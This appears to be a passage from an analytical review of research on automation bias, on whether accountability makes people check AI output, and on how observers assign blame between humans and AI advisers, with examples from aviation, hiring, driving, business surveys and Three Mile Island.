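On these assumptions, the extra reviews make up for the missed errors, so the company pays for 22 more reviews per 100 managers without getting better documents. The assumptions are probably optimistic, because the errors one person misses tend to be the harder ones, and the second reviewer may also have heard that ALEX-3 is an employee.

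### Other experiments on labels

Hinds and colleagues found that giving a robot a higher or lower rank hardly changed how responsible students felt. This fits the average result here better than the subgroup result. But few students in 2004 could have worked under a robot. If Wiles and colleagues are right about credibility, such labels could have a larger effect as AI employees become familiar.

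A label can also affect how much effort people volunteer. *AI attribution alone cuts discretionary effort by 13%* (Smith, 2026) describes an experiment by the economists Milena Nikolova, Viliana Milanova and Feicheng Wang with 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw three slogans about drinking more water, which the researchers credited either to a marketing professional or to AI software. They could then choose to write their own slogan. Those who thought the examples came from AI put in 13% less voluntary effort, although they found the task almost as meaningful as the others did.

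That experiment compared an AI with a human, not a tool with an employee, and writing an optional slogan isn't checking. But people's effort changed while their ratings of the task barely did, which is a reason not to rely on what people report about their own attitudes. Wiles and colleagues' survey gives a similar reason for caution. Managers whose companies had AI on the chart were more likely than the others to say they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% compared with 59%).

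## Does holding people accountable make them check more?

If people check a machine's work less because the result no longer feels like theirs, holding them accountable for it should make them check more. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, first with students and airline pilots in simulated cockpits and later with combat displays, hospital schedules and job applications. Accountability reduced errors in some experiments and had no detectable effect in others. Research on accountability between people suggests when it should work, but only partly explains why the results differ.

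### A monitor that sometimes fails

The early research used a simple flight task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students fly eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them the monitor could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

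Out of 100 events, the monitor handled 88 correctly. It stayed silent on six occasions when the student needed to act, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The averages in Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, give these rates:

| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an event that the monitor didn't announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed a false instruction | 65% | Not applicable |
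| Handled an ordinary event correctly | 94% | 82% |

(The first row is more lenient than the third, because any response, even the wrong button, counted as having noticed the event.)

Overall, the monitor did more good than harm. Students who had it got about 89 of the 100 events right, compared with 84 for those without it. But it led them to make mistakes that students without it hardly ever made. Cummings says the students almost always followed the false instructions, which is too strong. Nearly all of them followed at least one, but on average they followed about four in six.

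After the flights, the students with a monitor rated how far it had let them "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more had made more errors of both kinds, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. Skitka describes a similar effect in a study without an automated aid, where people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. But the students gave their ratings at the end, and someone who had relied on the monitor for an hour might well agree that it had taken over the responsibility. To find out whether responsibility affects checking, the researchers had to vary it themselves.

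### Students who had to explain themselves

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such an experiment in 2000. According to Cummings, the participants had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights, and they made fewer omission and commission errors and did better at the task overall. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues add in *Check the box!* (2023) that the improvement came from making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and that the participants knew they would be held responsible before they started.

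People who were held accountable followed fewer false instructions and missed fewer of the events that the monitor didn't announce, which suggests that they were watching the gauges more closely. If accountability had only made them more hesitant to press buttons, they would still have followed fewer false instructions, but they would have missed more of the unannounced events.

It also matters that these people were held accountable for something that checking improves. A loan officer has a reason to open the carpenter's file if she is accountable for the accuracy of her decisions, but a reason to leave it closed if she is accountable for how many files she clears in an hour.

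Definitions of accountability in this literature can assume that it makes people check more. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) quotes the 2000 paper's description of accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and adopts a similar definition for its own experiment. Under that definition, accountability can't fail to increase attention, because an officer who expected an interview and still skipped the file wouldn't count as accountable. Whether accountability increases attention is an open question only if expecting the interview counts as accountability regardless of what people then do.

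Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, also found a benefit from accountability. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. If the students were divided evenly among the four combinations of reliability and accountability, each group had only about 13. The result also doesn't show that accountable students checked more, because ignoring an aid that is wrong 40% of the time may work about as well as checking it.

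### Pilots who felt accountable anyway

Experienced professionals responded differently. In 1998 the same research group published an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulator with a modern automated cockpit. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. On further analysis, the researchers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

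It is tempting to conclude that accountability works once people internalise it. But the researchers did not assign this feeling to anyone, so the pilots who had it may have differed from the others in many ways. Some pilots are more conscientious, for example, and conscientiousness could make them both check more and feel more accountable. Suppose that half of a group of 100 pilots are careful and half are casual, with these invented rates:

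| | Careful pilots | Casual pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Report feeling accountable | 80% | 20% |
| Double-check the automation | 80% | 40% |

Suppose also that the feeling has no effect on checking within either half. Of the 50 pilots who report feeling accountable, 40 are careful and 10 are casual, so 36 of them (72%) double-check. Of the 50 who don't report it, 24 (48%) double-check. The feeling predicts checking quite well in this group, but increasing it would not make the pilots check more.

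Checking could also affect how accountable pilots say they felt. A pilot who has just cross-checked every warning can comfortably say he felt accountable for his use of the automation, while one who has followed a false alarm may prefer to say he didn't. Researchers are also more likely to find a pattern by chance when they look for one after their main comparison has failed.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had reported the same pattern two years earlier for both students and pilots, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also reported it, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Both summaries compare people who saw themselves as accountable with people who didn't, rather than the groups the researchers had assigned. So although they describe accountability as a remedy for automation bias, they add little evidence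 that it causes people to check more.

The lack of an effect from imposed accountability is better evidence, because random assignment would spread the careful pilots across the groups. But it doesn't show that accountability is useless to pilots, who already answer to an airline and a regulator for how they fly. An experimenter's questions may have added almost nothing to that. Students have much less at stake to begin with, so they have more room to change. If this is the explanation, a bank whose managers already review officers' decisions every month shouldn't expect much from another layer of review.

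Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system gave a false engine fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

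The 1998 experiment also found that pilots tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any scheme that asks people to explain themselves afterwards. A pilot could sincerely describe signs of a fire that never appeared, and an investigator with only his account would conclude that he had checked. The officer who denied the carpenter's loan after ten seconds might likewise remember seeing something worrying in the carpenter's bank statements.

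### A duty to check, or a reason to

Kupfer and colleagues studied a situation closer to the bank's. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, played HR professionals with a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, and then did the same for a second job. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open applicants' pages to find these mistakes.

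Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors, so verifying the ratings was essential. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The dashboard recorded which pages each person opened.

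| Group | Detailed pages opened, first job | Detailed pages opened, second job | Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warned of errors | 15.2 | 14.8 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

In the first task, the warned group opened significantly more of the detailed pages than the group with the basic description. In the second task, the only material it used significantly more than that group was applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which were one level deeper in the dashboard. People who read about their responsibility did not check significantly more on any measure. Neither instruction led to significantly better choices, but all three groups chose more than four suitable applicants on average, so there was little room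 for improvement.

This experiment is a weaker test of the diffusion explanation than it appears, because its measure of felt responsibility mentions a law that only one group had read about. Participants rated their agreement with a single statement, that they had checked the dashboard "as I felt responsible for the selection decision due to the GDPR" (the data protection law). The responsible group scored 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the group with the basic description, and the researchers report that their instruction raised felt responsibility. But a participant in another group could feel entirely responsible and still disagree with the statement, because that feeling had nothing to do with the law.

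The null result is also uncertain. In the first task, the responsible group opened about two more detailed pages than the group with the basic description (95% confidence interval: roughly four fewer to eight more). Eight more pages would be almost double the basic group's number, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. A rough calculation from the published averages gives p ≈ 0.08 for the difference between the warned and responsible groups on the same measure. The evidence favours the warning but doesn't establish that it works better than responsibility.

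The warned group's extra checking may not have been very thorough either. In the first task, it averaged 121 seconds on applicants' main pages, against 234 for the group with the basic description, although the differences in time were not significant. It opened more pages without spending more time on the main ones, much as the Berlin students looked at gauges without taking in the readings. Its members also rated their own decisions higher (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72), although they hadn't chosen better applicants.

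An experiment in Skitka's NASA report had broadly similar results. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the same flight task with the same kind of monitor. The training came in three versions, and the monitor gave six false instructions.

| What the training told students | False instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the monitor's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
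| They must check, because people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the last version significantly reduced commission errors. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because an instruction's arrival prompts people to check it, but nothing prompts them to check when an instruction is missing.

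In both experiments, warning people about how the machine or its users go wrong had more effect than telling them that checking was their duty. This fits the reasoned-choice explanation, since a warning, unlike a reminder of duty, raises people's estimate of how often errors occur. But the warnings may also have drawn people's attention to the evidence, and neither experiment separates these two explanations.

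### When accountability ought to work

Most research on accountability concerns people judging other people or their arguments. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it in 1999. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and faced an unknown audience. Wilkins objects that workers usually know their audience, such as a manager. The important thing, though, is whether they know that person's views. The loan officer may have worked with her manager for years and still not know whether he would have approved the carpenter's loan.

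Both conditions are fairly intuitive. Someone who learns of an interview only after deciding can't go back and look at the evidence, so she can only defend what she did. Someone who knows what the interviewer wants to hear can say it without much thought. In one of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, people who expected to justify their opinions to somebody with a different position either shifted their opinions or thought about them in more complex ways. Shifting takes less work, but people can only do it when they know which way to shift.

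Tetlock also found that accountability made people give less weight to the information they received first. Cummings considers the tendency to favor early information akin to automation bias. The comparison seems reasonable for an advising AI, since the officer often sees its recommendation first.

A third condition is what people have to answer for. The officer can be held accountable for whether the loan turned out well (outcome accountability) or for how she reached the decision (process accountability). Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which process accountability improved performance but outcome accountability did not. The officer can control how she decides, but even a sound loan can go bad. If she answers only for outcomes, she may also get away with a careless decision because the AI happened to be right.

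Wilkins's experiment met these conditions unusually well. Forty students each scheduled patients in a simulated hospital while a computer agent ran another. Both hospitals needed doctors, nurses and surgeons, and could lend them to each other. Before playing, half of the students read that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The others were told that a broken hard drive was preventing the researchers from collecting data.

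| | Expected an interview | Expected no record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

Students who expected the interview lent the agent significantly more staff and treated significantly fewer patients themselves. The small change in the total was not significant. Wilkins interprets the sharing as greater engagement with the system as a whole. The students may equally have wanted to look good, since generosity towards a partner is easy to explain to an interviewer. They had no output from the agent to verify, so the experiment measures cooperation, not checking. The control group not only expected no interview but also thought that nothing was being recorded, and people who think that may behave differently from people doing an ordinary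 task.

We can compare this experiment with the two others for which the form of accountability is reasonably clear:

| Experiment | Announced in advance? | What people had to justify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights (2000) | Yes | Strategies and outcomes | Fewer errors |
| Job applicants | Yes | Reasoning behind the choice | No detectable change in checking |
| Hospital scheduling | Yes | Strategies | More sharing, no clear gain in total |

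Timing can't explain why the results differ, because all three studies announced accountability in advance. The distinction between process and outcome accountability doesn't explain much either. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their participants may have felt responsible for the outcome rather than the process, but they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. That is process accountability, which on the usual theory should have made them check more.

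A more promising explanation is that people respond differently when they know what their audience expects. The participants choosing applicants read that the law required them to verify the ratings, and pilots know which procedures their airline expects them to follow. The students in the hospital game, however, didn't know what the expert would think of their strategies. People who know the standard may prepare to say that they met it instead of looking for weaknesses in their decisions. But no experiment here varied what people knew about the audience, and the studies also differed in their tasks, measures and strength of instructions.

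Another possible explanation, from Kupfer and colleagues, is that people in a laboratory already expect someone to evaluate them, so the supposedly unaccountable group may feel quite accountable. This could make the effect of added accountability look smaller in all of these experiments than it would in an office where nobody ever asks people to account for their work.

### Time, and decisions that are easy to defend

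*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which seems to describe the same hospital experiment as Wilkins's thesis, reports that the accountable participants took longer. The delay is reasonable when it helps someone catch a wrong denial, but less so when the AI is right and a customer is waiting.

A more serious problem is that people may choose whatever is easiest to defend, which will often be the AI's recommendation, as it was for the recruiting director Lee and colleagues interviewed. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary published by Tech Policy Press, argues that performance incentives and approval from superiors can make relying on automation socially as well as cognitively rational.

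An example with invented numbers shows how accountability could backfire. After reading about the hospital bill, the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong to deny the carpenter's loan. If she overrules it and the carpenter defaults, she loses 10 points for displeasing her manager. If she follows it and the denial was a mistake, she loses only 2, because she can point to the recommendation.

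| Her choice | Chance that it is wrong | Penalty if it is wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule the AI | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| Follow the AI | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |

She follows the AI although she thinks it is probably wrong. With these penalties, she would have to be more than 83% sure that it was wrong before overruling it. Doubling both penalties would make her more accountable, but the threshold would stay at 83%. It would also do little to make her check, because evidence that left her only 60% or 70% sure would not change her decision. If the penalties for the two mistakes were equal, she would overrule the AI whenever she thought it was probably wrong.

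Accountability could also direct an officer's attention to the wrong evidence. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite Lerner and Tetlock's review for the claim that accountable people consider potentially relevant cues more carefully. They add that people are likely to be told an AI adviser's accuracy rate. An officer preparing for questions might therefore study the AI's 99% accuracy rate, which gives her a good general defence, instead of the carpenter's file.

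Process accountability avoids some of this, because the officer has to show that she examined the evidence whether or not she agreed with the AI. It can also work with smaller penalties when errors are rare. In the earlier example, an officer who felt 50% responsible skipped a check that cost $20 because it was worth only $16 to her. Suppose her manager now asks about 5% of her files, and being unable to discuss one is as unpleasant to her as losing $100. This adds $5 to the value of a check, making it worth $21, so she opens the file.

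Outcome accountability would need a much larger penalty to have the same effect. At the 1% error rate in that example, a check prevents a bad decision in only 0.8% of files. Each uncaught error would have to cost her $625 to add $5 to the value of a check, even if the bank discovered every error. Many wrong denials go undiscovered because the bank doesn't find out whether a rejected customer would have repaid.

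Some evidence from research without AI suggests that detailed justification helps. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, an experiment with 247 undergraduates, students who had to justify their performance ratings to the experimenter in writing rated simulated subordinates more accurately. The students had watched videos of the subordinates, so they had evidence to refer to.

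The manager's question has to be about the evidence too. If he asks only whether the officer opened the file, she can open it without reading it and say yes. If he asks weeks later what she saw, she may remember what she expected to see. If he asked her to note the cause of the bankruptcy before she approves the denial, it would be harder for her to answer without reading the hospital bill.

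## Whom do observers blame when a human and an AI fail together?

An officer who expects a bigger penalty for overruling the AI than for following it is guessing how other people will judge her. Her manager, the carpenter and perhaps a court may all do so, each knowing only a few facts about how she and the AI divided the work. Researchers have mostly studied such judgements by describing an incident and asking people how responsible each party was. In one experiment, participants could also take money away from the person they were judging.

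### A driver with an assistant

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people recruited online read a short story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that communicates by speech or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some versions and inactive in others, and the story ended in either a crash or a near miss. Each person read one version and rated their agreement with statements about the driver's and the assistant's responsibility, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

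| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the driver's rating when the assistant was active | −28 | −43 |
| Change in the assistant's rating when it was active | +47 | +137 |
| Driver's rating minus the assistant's, assistant inactive | 143 | 165 |
| Driver's rating minus the assistant's, assistant active | 68 | −14 |

Readers held the driver less responsible when the assistant was active, but after a crash they still held the driver far more responsible than the assistant. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

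The slider in the bank stories forced the two ratings to add up to a fixed total, but here readers rated the driver and the assistant separately. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating rose about three times as much as the driver's fell. A slider can hide the fact that people evidently don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out.

On average, readers were at best neutral about whether the active AI assistant was responsible for the crash, so Longin and colleagues' conclusion that people hold AI assistants responsible is too strong for this case. Readers only rejected the idea less firmly than when the assistant was inactive. The driver's average rating can't have been above 100, so the inactive assistant's was at most −43. The active assistant's average was 47 points higher, which makes it at most 4 and probably below zero.

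The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars collided. Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias and compare it to a known tendency to see human advisers as more in control when things go well. The difference could also reflect sensible judgement, since the researchers describe the two endings as a warning that did or did not prevent the accident. A driver who stops in time after a warning may well have stopped because of it, but a warning the driver fails to act on does not contribute to the crash.

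### Is it a tool?

When asked directly, readers said the AI assistant was more like a tool than an agent. Longin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 194 new people read the crash story with a warning device that didn't use AI. These readers also called the device a tool, but they rated it 14 points less responsible when it was active, whereas the AI assistant's rating had risen by 47 points.

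The researchers also conclude that only AI relieves the driver of responsibility, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The ordinary device lowered the driver's rating by 17 points, and the AI lowered it by 28. The paper's regression gives p = 0.16 for the 17-point fall, although the reported 95% confidence interval (6 to 29 points) excludes zero. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives p ≈ 0.2 for the difference between 17 and 28, so chance could easily explain it. Describing a device as AI clearly increases the responsibility that people assign to the device, but it may not reduce the user's responsibility much further. If a bank renamed its old credit-scoring program an AI, customers might blame the program more without blaming the loan officer any less.

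In these stories the driver stayed in control and the assistant could only advise. Longin and colleagues cite several earlier studies for the claim that people judge AI systems to be as responsible as humans when the AI makes traffic decisions, alone or with a human. But one of those studies, a 2020 paper by Edmond Awad and colleagues, is titled *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, which suggests a less equal result. The title covers only cases where both made a mistake, so people could still blame a car as much as a human when only one of them did.

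### Paying to punish

Answering on a slider is free, and people may not act on their answers. So in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people punish someone at their own expense.

The researchers first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some decision-makers had first read advice to choose the selfish option or the generous one, written either by another participant or by GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators, a representative sample of people in the United States, judged every combination of choice and advice. For each combination, an evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the decision-maker. The researchers picked a tenth of the evaluators at random and carried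 out one of their decisions for real money, at £4 per 100 points.

| What the decision-maker did | No advice | Human advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish choice, as advised | 5.41 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Selfish choice, against advice | 5.41 | 6.21 | 6.03 |
| Generous choice, as advised | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Generous choice, against advice | 1.92 | 2.24 | 2.21 |

(The numbers are average points spent on punishment. The "no advice" figures are the same in both rows for each choice because there was no advice to follow or defy. The paper also prints 1.17 for one of the figures in the third row, but its regression implies 1.71.)

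Evaluators punished selfish decision-makers about 20% less if they had followed selfish advice, and about 13% more if they had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference. This null result is fairly convincing, because the 95% confidence interval for selfish advice that was followed rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point out of 20. Each evaluator also judged both kinds of adviser, so anyone who thought the difference mattered could easily have acted on it.

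After each punishment, evaluators divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators gave human advisers 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. When the decision-maker had acted selfishly against generous advice, they gave both kinds of adviser about 16. As in the bank stories, evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but whether the decision-maker had followed the advice made roughly ten times as much difference.

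Leib and colleagues see a gap between what people believe and what they do, since evaluators assigned responsibility differently for human and AI advice but did not punish differently. They suggest that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for more punishment, or may have thought less about the adviser when asked only about the decision-maker. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the difference in responsibility was too small to affect punishment, in which case there may be no gap to explain. The data support this explanation. Among selfish decision-makers, those who followed advice were held about 20 points less responsible than those who defied it, and evaluators spent 1.8 points less on punishing them. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

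The researchers had not registered a prediction about the responsibility question, and the two-point difference only just reached significance (p = 0.036). The question also used a fixed total, like the slider in the bank stories. Evaluators had read that the AI writes by predicting the next word, like predictive text on a phone. This description probably made it seem less autonomous than an AI agent that plans and carries out its own work, but evaluators gave it more than a third of the responsibility when people followed its advice.

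These results are hard to apply to the bank mainly because they concern selfish choices, not mistakes. The decision-makers knew what each option would do, and the adviser had no extra information. A loan officer follows an AI partly because it may predict defaults better than she does, which could be a much better excuse than having been told to keep the money.

### What the person could have done

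Observers may assign blame by imagining how the harm could have been avoided. On this account, if they can easily imagine the officer opening the file and stopping the letter, they blame her, even if she had little reason to open it. This would fit with how Nyilasy and colleagues used perceived autonomy to explain the bank stories. It would also mean that an override button could expose the officer to blame whether or not she could have used it sensibly.

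The punishment experiment partly tests this explanation. Generous advice shows what a selfish person could have done instead, so evaluators should punish selfishness more harshly after it, and they did. By the same reasoning, people who were generous despite selfish advice should look better than generous people who received no advice, because the obvious alternative was worse. However, evaluators punished those who went against selfish advice slightly more, by about 0.3 points out of 20, which suggests that some observers dislike it when people disregard advice.

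The driving stories are harder to interpret. A warning makes it easier to imagine the driver braking, and Longin and colleagues considered that a better-informed driver might seem more responsible. Readers instead rated the driver less responsible when the assistant was active. However, the car in the comparison stories always had an assistant that was inactive, so some readers may have thought the driver should have switched it on. In that case, part of the 28-point difference comes from readers faulting the driver who went without help rather than excusing the driver who had it. The 17-point difference for the ordinary warning device also fits this account, since a driver can fail to switch on any device.

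Longin and colleagues asked readers whether the driver and the assistant could have acted differently, but they don't include this judgement when they list those that followed the same pattern as responsibility (blame, praise and causal influence). The human always had the final say in both their experiment and the punishment experiment, so neither can show how much blame a person attracts merely by having the power to override a machine that acts by itself.

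### The safest choice for someone who fears blame

The officer can use the punishment experiment to work out what she should do if she cares only about how others judge her. Suppose that observers would treat a bad decision about a loan as the evaluators treated a selfish choice, and a good decision as they treated a generous one. Averaging over human and AI advice gives these penalties:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
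|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| She overrules it | 6.1 | 2.2 |

If she thinks there is a 60% chance the AI is wrong to deny the carpenter's loan, following it has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 1.7 + 0.6 × 4.3, or about 3.3 points. Overruling it has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 6.1 + 0.6 × 2.2, or about 3.8. To minimize her expected penalty, she should follow the AI even though she thinks it is probably wrong, and overrule it only if she is more than about 68% sure that it is wrong.

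This is less extreme than the invented penalties in the earlier example, which required her to be 83% sure, but it would still discourage her from overruling the AI. The exact threshold is uncertain because observers may forgive an honest mistake about a loan more readily than a selfish choice. They may also not learn what the AI recommended, and the penalties for following and overruling it can differ only if someone does. A bank that records every recommendation could therefore make its officers more reluctant to disagree.

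The source of the advice should matter much less to her. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. Judging by the punishment experiment, choosing human advice would lower their perceived responsibility by only about two points out of 100 and would not measurably reduce their punishment.

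Following advice also reduces punishment without removing it. Evaluators still spent 4.3 points punishing people who had followed selfish advice, compared with 1.7 for those who had followed generous advice. Courts have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated material, according to reports cited by Leib and colleagues. Courts expect lawyers to check what they file, even if an AI produced it.

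### Comparing the influences on blame

The studies used different scales, but we can compare them roughly by expressing each change as a percentage of the full scale. The table includes two experiments described earlier: Nyilasy and colleagues' bank stories and Liu and Li's story about a legal reviewer.

| What changed | Study | Fall in the human's responsibility (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI did most of the analysis instead of only finding and organising documents | Liu and Li | 28 |
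| The decision-maker followed advice instead of defying it | Leib and colleagues | 17 to 22 |
| An AI assistant was active instead of inactive before a crash | Longin and colleagues | 14 |
| The partner was a human instead of an AI | Nyilasy and colleagues | 7 to 13 |
| An ordinary warning device was active instead of inactive before a crash | Longin and colleagues | 9 |
| The adviser was a human instead of an AI, and the decision-maker followed the advice | Leib and colleagues | 2 to 3 |

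Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because the questions and stories varied so much. But the two largest changes concern what the human contributed to the decision, while the smallest concerns only the kind of adviser they had.

Acting last doesn't seem to be enough to attract most of the blame. When the AI did most of the analysis, readers rated it as more responsible, even though the legal reviewer still acted last. The decision-makers in the punishment experiment received most of the responsibility even when they followed advice, but they had made the choice themselves, while the reviewer had mostly confirmed the AI's. An officer who approves finished letters is more like the reviewer, although her customers may not know how little she did.

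The power to intervene and the AI's apparent autonomy probably also matter, but neither Liu and Li's story nor the bank stories isolated their effects.

### What business leaders say

A company has to decide who will answer for an AI's mistakes before it knows the details of any particular one. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School included this problem in their annual AI survey, which they published with the market research firm GBK Collective in October 2026. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents the study as *The Adaptive Advantage*. The researchers surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees of American companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

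More than 1,000 of the respondents were business leaders, from managers to founders. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports how they answered when asked who is responsible for an AI's consequential error:

| Who is responsible | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | About 25% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% |
| The company's risk team | About 25% |
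| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

Some of the leaders may have given different answers because they were imagining different arrangements, not because they disagree about principles. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese account of the study, reports that in 48% of the managers' companies, the AI does the work but a person must approve it first. In 35%, the AI offers suggestions or drafts and a person makes the decision. In the other 17%, it acts autonomously while people monitor it or check samples. A leader who pictures an employee approving a bad letter could reasonably hold the employee responsible, while one who pictures an AI sending letters overnight could just as reasonably hold the risk team that allowed it responsible. The researchers would have to give everyone the same case to find out how much they disagree.

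Many leaders may not have had a settled opinion to report. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they had never thought about it.

The survey answers that Entrepreneur lists don't include the AI itself, although people in the experiments readily gave an AI some of the responsibility. Someone reading about a crash can simply hold a machine responsible, but a company needs a person who can explain the error, compensate the customer and change the system. The survey is therefore better evidence about accountability than about blame.

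Surveys by software vendors suggest similar confusion, though vendors have an interest in finding problems that their products address. Startups Magazine reports that in a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, 20% of workers blamed the end user when an AI agent failed, 18% blamed IT teams and 9% blamed the agent's creator. Another 39% said that no one was responsible or that they didn't know who was.

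Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers in the United States. Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey. Three-quarters of respondents expected IT leadership to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Yet six in ten said that IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use at their company. If both are true, companies will often blame IT leaders for agents that IT never formally approved.

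An incident at a large American retailer shows why the leaders in the Wharton survey could split three ways. Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring company Teramind, told Bloomberg that an employee had used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in its instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. No one had to approve the messages, so there was no approver to blame. An observer could fault the employee for the instructions, the manager for not reviewing them, or the risk team for letting an AI write to thousands of customers unsupervised.

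## When do operators take the blame for failures they could not prevent?

Nobody had to approve the retailer's 18,000 emails, so people looking for someone to blame had several candidates. The choice looks easier when an operator was at the controls or an approver had just clicked yes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people then tend to blame the operator too much. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and the technology appears sound.

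Elish writes about how the public and the press see accidents, especially in the United States, and not about legal liability, although she expects these perceptions to influence courts and official reports. A confusing control panel and a hasty press release can be enough for an operator to be blamed, without anyone planning it.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pumps started, but their water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought the system had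 too much water and turned off pumps that could have helped to cool the core, and more than a third of the core melted.

Elish stresses how little the operators could see. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. She also writes that nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but she seems to be wrong. The president's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, described two lights that did. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

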